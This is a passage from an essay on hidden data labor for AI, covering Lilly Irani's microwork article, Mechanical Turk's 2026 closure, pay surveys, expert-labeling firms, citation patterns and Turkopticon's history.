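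The synthetic summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones did (40 percent against 31 percent), but they were also much more alike. They were good enough for a requester who just wanted a decent summary, though asking ChatGPT directly would probably have been cheaper. But someone studying how people summarize, or selling the text as human writing, needed summaries that people had written.

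The design that Irani describes hid workers from requesters, so requesters also couldn't tell when a machine was doing the work.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026. On the same day, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, it stopped accepting new customers for two related services that label and review data. This suggests a wider retreat from the business. News that Mechanical Turk would shut down completely came on August 25, and the service ended on September 30.

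In its notice, Amazon explained the decision only as "following an assessment". The Decoder says the EPFL finding undermined the platform's value, which is plausible, but Amazon didn't cite it. According to The Next Web, Pawloski told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years. Amazon had put less into improving it, and many workers had moved to competitors.

Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the closure banner, and that most workers she encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon emailed workers two days after the headlines. Workers on the service, which was built so that customers could drop them without notice, had about five weeks before it closed.

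The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models. Pawloski says Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific have taken business from Amazon. Some of these firms employ people or hire them for long projects, so they don't all hide workers the way Mechanical Turk did.

### Data workers in 2025

Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The workers came from 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available.

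The organizations recruited people through social media and worker networks, and a union has reason to look for grievances, so the survey can't establish what data workers in general earn. Still, $15 an hour is about twice the federal minimum wage, and well above the Mechanical Turk estimates from the 2010s even after adjusting for inflation. Low pay persists in this work, but it is less extreme for these workers.

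Contracts hide these raters more than code does. Some people who rate Google's products work for GlobalLogic, and others for one of at least seven staffing firms that supply it. One rater told the researchers that recruiters "sell the idea" of being at Google, but the job came without holiday pay or sick leave. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results at Telus, said people like him were treated as "little more than employee ID numbers". Irani's argument about status fits these accounts quite well, even though the workers have employers, job titles and colleagues.

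Rahman and Sultana (2025) complicate the question of status in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*. Over eight months in 2024 and 2025, they interviewed 34 people in Bangladesh who worked through online platforms and spent almost 60 hours observing classes at training centers. Clients made workers sign non-disclosure agreements, barred them from showing finished work in their portfolios, and sometimes threatened legal action if they claimed credit for it.

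Yet people in low-income communities often saw the same work as a prestigious tech job. Some workers posed as Americans to get it, using borrowed IDs and software that disguised their location. A worker can therefore have high status among neighbors despite having low status with clients. Irani describes only workers' status with clients, which determines who gets credit for the product.

Only 15 of the 34 participants did data annotation, and many worked as designers or web developers, so the study is only partly about AI training. Rahman and Sultana also recruited participants partly through training centers and charities, where people who regard the work as a good career are probably easier to find.

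### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

As chatbots improved, AI companies needed examples and corrections that most people can't provide. Four strangers may judge whether a headline is sad as well as an expert can, but they are unlikely to find the flaw in a contract as well as a lawyer can. Specialized firms now recruit professionals to set problems for models and grade their answers.

Mercor is the best-known of these companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced on November 10 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He writes that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it". Mercor has a financial reason to feature its workers in its advertising, whereas microwork startups once had a financial reason to keep theirs in the background.

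Hidden work, low status and low pay don't always go together. Doctors who work on AI training data keep their status on the platform, and their presence makes the product more impressive to buyers. The women who programmed early computers worked in plain view and still lost the credit. Status seems to depend more on who does the work, and how hard they are to replace, than on whether the customer can see them.

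Irani could reply that her argument is about tedious work, which embarrasses people who think of themselves as creative, and that writing hard legal problems for a model isn't tedious. That seems right, but it limits the argument to part of today's data work. The experts also remain anonymous in one sense, because Mercor advertises their profession, not their names, and a person who gets good legal advice from a chatbot doesn't learn which lawyers helped train it.

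It is harder to say how far experts' pay and terms have improved with their status. The clearest statement concerns Snorkel AI, a competitor that investors valued at $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). According to a Chinese financial news item, CFi.CN's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), Snorkel works with tens of thousands of experts, and its business model allows it to pay them more while protecting its margins. The item gives no hourly rate. Some of AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents worked for Mercor, but their $15 median is based mostly on workers at other companies.

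Forbes estimates that each of Mercor's three founders is worth $4.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor's $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026). Experts can be well paid and still receive a small share of what their work is worth to the company, but we can't calculate that share from the company's valuation, because it is based on expected future profits.

Investors also still prefer technology companies to labor companies. CFi.CN emphasizes that Snorkel mainly sells finished data rather than people's services. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had grown from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, so investors valued it at up to ten times that projection. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.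 It also claims more than five million experts in its network. Amazon's experience with 500,000 registered workers suggests that not all of these experts are actually working, but a large pool would still make any one of them easier to replace.

### Labels without workers

AI models now do some of the labeling. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues cited studies in which language models labeled text better than crowd workers and, in one case, better than experts. At Snorkel, according to CFi.CN, experts design the scenarios and grading criteria, and thousands of specialized models do much of the checking.

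Models do the checking, so there is no worker to hide at that step. People earlier wrote the text and made the judgments that those models learned from, but calling all of them hidden workers would stretch Irani's argument. Her account of how requesters see themselves depends on current workers whose presence would make the requesters uncomfortable.

Replacing workers with models doesn't settle whether cost or self-image better explains why requesters kept workers out of sight. A requester who wanted cheap labels would switch to a model, and so would one who disliked feeling like a boss. The market for experts is better evidence, because AI companies openly buy human judgment there even though machine labels are available. Discomfort at depending on other people's work therefore can't be a strong motive for them. They may be less comfortable about depending on the people who rate search results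 for $15 an hour, whom they still hire through layers of contractors.

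## How later research has cited and revised the article

*Lilly Irani* (2024), a list of her publications by the citation aggregator Exaly, shows 278 citations for "The Cultural Work of Microwork" as of February 1, 2024. The total is almost certainly higher now, nearly three years later. The article was her third most cited work. Her most cited, with 609 citations, was a 2010 study she co-wrote on who Mechanical Turk's workers were.

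Other databases give different totals. Web of Science and Scopus count citations from selected journals and conferences, while Google Scholar also includes theses, preprints and other online material, so its totals are usually higher. Because the article has two publication dates, software that matches references can mistake it for two articles. Even Irani and Silberman (2016), in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, list it under 2013, the year it went online, but give the volume number of the 2015 print issue.

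### What researchers cite it for

Citation counts include both papers that build on Irani's argument and papers that only mention her in a list. Four papers published between 2022 and 2025 give some idea of the mix, though the sample is small and three of them are about data work for AI.

*Neither work nor leisure* (Muldoon and Apostolidis, 2023), a study of microworkers in the United Kingdom, cites Irani in passing in its opening sentence, as one of three sources showing that microwork has attracted growing attention. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) first cites her similarly, on the growth of the data industry, and then twice more in lists of research on difficult working conditions, unfair employment and unequal power.

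*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) cites Irani's article on the control and surveillance of workers and on the way the industry puts speed and scale ahead of workers' wellbeing. (*Dispositif* is Michel Foucault's term for a network of ideas, practices and objects through which power operates.) It also cites the article, with two other sources, for the claim that companies keep workers out of public view so that AI looks neutral and efficient.

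Rahman and Sultana, who studied online workers in Bangladesh, cite the article for the claim that a distributed workforce sustains the daily operation of AI systems. The claim is reasonable for Mechanical Turk, but most of the article is about something else.

These passages most often cite the article as evidence about working conditions and power. Only one cites Irani specifically for the hiding of workers, and none cites her for a theory of status, even though she had set questions of fairness aside to write about status.

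One reason may be that they have another source on hidden workers. All three papers on AI cite *Ghost Work*, a 2019 book by the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, and Rahman and Sultana adapted the term "ghostcrafting" from it. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, contrast the "celebrity status" of AI researchers with the anonymity of the people who label their data. This contrast is close to Irani's argument, but they cite Gray and Suri, among others, for it and never cite Irani.

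### What "hidden labor" leaves out

Irani's claim about status suggests that people could know all about the workers and still think of them as the menial half of the industry. Readers who know her article only as a source on hidden labor, one of its minor points, will probably conclude instead that the problem is ignorance, and that telling customers about the workers would go a long way toward solving it.

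Chandhiramowuli and colleagues have evidence that bears on Irani's argument, although they don't present it as a test. Between June and August 2022, they observed two offices in India where young graduates labeled data and checked the output of AI systems. These workers had desks, colleagues and managers. Clients received regular reports on the number of tasks the workers had finished, their average time per task and their accuracy.

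The reports left out much of the workers' skill. One team checked the bills that an AI system produced for a shop without tills. When an adult came in with three children, who ran around grabbing things that the adult then rejected, three or four workers split up the video. Each followed one child, and together they worked out what the family had taken. The office's records allowed for only one person per task, so there was nowhere to enter this teamwork.

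The counts also discouraged workers from using their judgment on the hard cases that the system needed people to handle. At the second office a worker named Teju couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game, and neither could the colleagues she asked. One of them told her to skip it, because a drop in accuracy would get them all called into a meeting.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that the counts reported to clients make the work look simple and repetitive, which affects how much employers pay for it and what careers it leads to. A client can have a great deal of information about workers and still see none of their judgment. This seems to me the most useful extension of Irani's argument in the sample, because it describes how work comes to look menial even when nobody is hiding the workers. But the study covers only two offices, and it doesn't show that clients who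 received different reports would pay more.

### Irani's own revisions

Irani (2015), in *Difference and Dependence among Digital Workers*, focuses more on the employers. She argues that the self-image of programmers and entrepreneurs depends on both employing data workers and keeping them at a distance. She calls the relationship "dependency and disavowal", meaning that employers rely on people whose contribution they don't acknowledge.

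This claim is stronger, and harder to defend, than the claim that hidden workers help their employers feel innovative. A programmer who sends requests to a language model can presumably feel just as innovative as one who sent them to Mechanical Turk. Employers needed the tedious work done, but their self-image may not have depended on a person doing it.

Another revision came from Irani's experience with Turkopticon, the site where workers reviewed requesters. It grew out of a 2008 survey on a workers' bill of rights that she ran with Silberman, and it launched in 2009. They conceived it partly as activist art that would provoke an argument about working conditions. It did, and it attracted 15 news articles between 2009 and 2015, with headlines such as "Mechanical Turk: Amazon's New Underclass".

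Workers followed this coverage closely on their forums, and some disliked it. One pointed out that the articles made workers look like dopes. In the usual story, technologists had built a digital sweatshop and better technologists had come to fix it, a pattern Irani and Silberman call the "design savior complex". One article's headline called Turkopticon "Union 2.0", but the article only briefly discussed the forums that workers had been running themselves before Turkopticon existed.

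Workers had also been doing technical work on Turkopticon, which the press did not report. In 2013 its founders discovered that a worker called Miku was running a copy of the site for use when their server was too slow. Many workers already knew about the copy. Another worker, Tjololo, wrote a tool that added Turkopticon's ratings to forum posts and could display them as rows of radiation symbols or hammers and sickles.

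The press had therefore made the same distinction between innovators and menial workers that Irani had found among requesters. Irani and Silberman admit that they had made it too, and they list "Difference and Dependence" among their earlier works that described a world in which some people program and others are programmed.

Their account supports Irani's view that the division matters, but it poses a problem for her explanation of where the division comes from. The journalists wrote about the workers' low pay and poor treatment, often with sympathy, and weren't looking at them through Amazon's interface, yet they still treated the designers as the people who could change things. If their account is right, the interface may have reinforced a ranking that was already common, and removing the interface wouldn't remove the ranking. The evidence is limited to one project's press coverage, as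 interpreted by the project's founders and users, but the founders had little to gain from criticizing stories that praised them.

### Is visibility enough?

Publicity could also do harm. Kristy Milland, who ran the forum TurkerNation, told Irani and Silberman that articles meant to shock readers with wages of $1 or $2 an hour had advertised those wages to employers. By her account, new employers arrived expecting to pay that little. Nobody measured how many did, but the effect is plausible.

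Irani and Silberman think it would help to publicize workers' skills instead of their misery, but they write that "showing the creativity is not enough", because it doesn't explain where the money goes. In their example, a worker who lives with her parents translates English phrases into Italian. A startup buys her translations by volume, and investors value the startup as a software company. Her love of Italian poetry improves the product and her parents' free housing lets her work for less, but the startup pays for neither. Recognizing her creativity would not necessarily change her pay.

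Miceli and Posada reach a similar conclusion from research on three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight people who had ordered data. One worker, Juan, said a platform had banned him despite his high accuracy and kept the money he had earned. He could have asked why in the company's chat channel, but he said people who asked questions there got banned. More public awareness of workers like Juan wouldn't by itself give them anyone to appeal to.

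Miceli and Posada propose making the rest of the industry visible to workers. Workers at the Argentine company said they would do better work if they knew more about the clients and their products. In one project on a Venezuelan platform, a requester wanted objects in road images labeled but provided no label for people sleeping or lying in the street. A worker who knew what the images were for, and could object without risking a ban, might have prevented a dangerous mistake.

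Workers still need to be able to act on better information. Turkopticon let them avoid a bad requester before accepting a task. They could also turn to university ethics boards, which can hold academic requesters to account, but businesses had no equivalent board. In 2014, a well-meaning researcher acted on Turkopticon in ways that workers found harmful. Workers and researchers, including Irani, then wrote guidelines for academics who used Mechanical Turk. According to Irani's page at UC San Diego, workers could cite these guidelines when they complained to an ethics board.

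Irani and Silberman also changed how they dealt with the press. They refused to help with a story unless the journalist also spoke to workers, and when a professor invited them to appear as experts in his online course, they sent him to workers instead. Milland organized a campaign in which workers wrote letters to Jeff Bezos, and The Atlantic and the Financial Times covered it with workers as the organizers. This suggests that coverage can change depending on who speaks to journalists, though better coverage does not necessarily raise workers' pay.

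### Turkopticon after its founders

A startup once offered to buy Turkopticon. Irani and Silberman declined, reasoning that the site's value came from reviews that workers had written. By 2016 it had more than 55,000 registered users and 287,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters, or about seven reviews per requester.

Turkopticon later became an organization led by workers. Krista Pawloski, a longtime Amazon Mechanical Turk worker, became one of its lead organizers in 2020. In her 2026 essay for In These Times, she says that Turkopticon has collected more than half a million reviews and has helped over 1,000 workers reverse mistaken suspensions in the past few years. These are the organization's own figures. Reversing the suspensions is arguably the more impressive achievement, since a suspended worker lost access to all work on the platform and a review site can't restore it.

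Turkopticon had no say in whether Mechanical Turk existed, and when Amazon closed the platform, it also closed the market that Turkopticon's half a million reviews described. Pawloski writes that dozens of workers contacted her when the news broke, and that Turkopticon had already begun supporting people on competing platforms.

### Irani's 2025 talks

Irani's recent talks focus more on power than on visibility. In *Deepening Worker Power Over AI*, a talk at a workshop on collective action at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, Irani (2025) discussed how researchers could support people who organize to influence algorithms, data and AI. She drew on more than a decade of work with Mechanical Turk workers, taxi and rideshare drivers, union members and communities under surveillance. She offered researchers four principles: relationality, response-ability, accountability and generosity.

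Irani's talk at the 2025 ACM Collective Intelligence conference was titled *Who is Steering AI? From Tech Oligarchs to Worker Power*. The published descriptions of the two talks contain no statement from her about AI safety or catastrophic risk.
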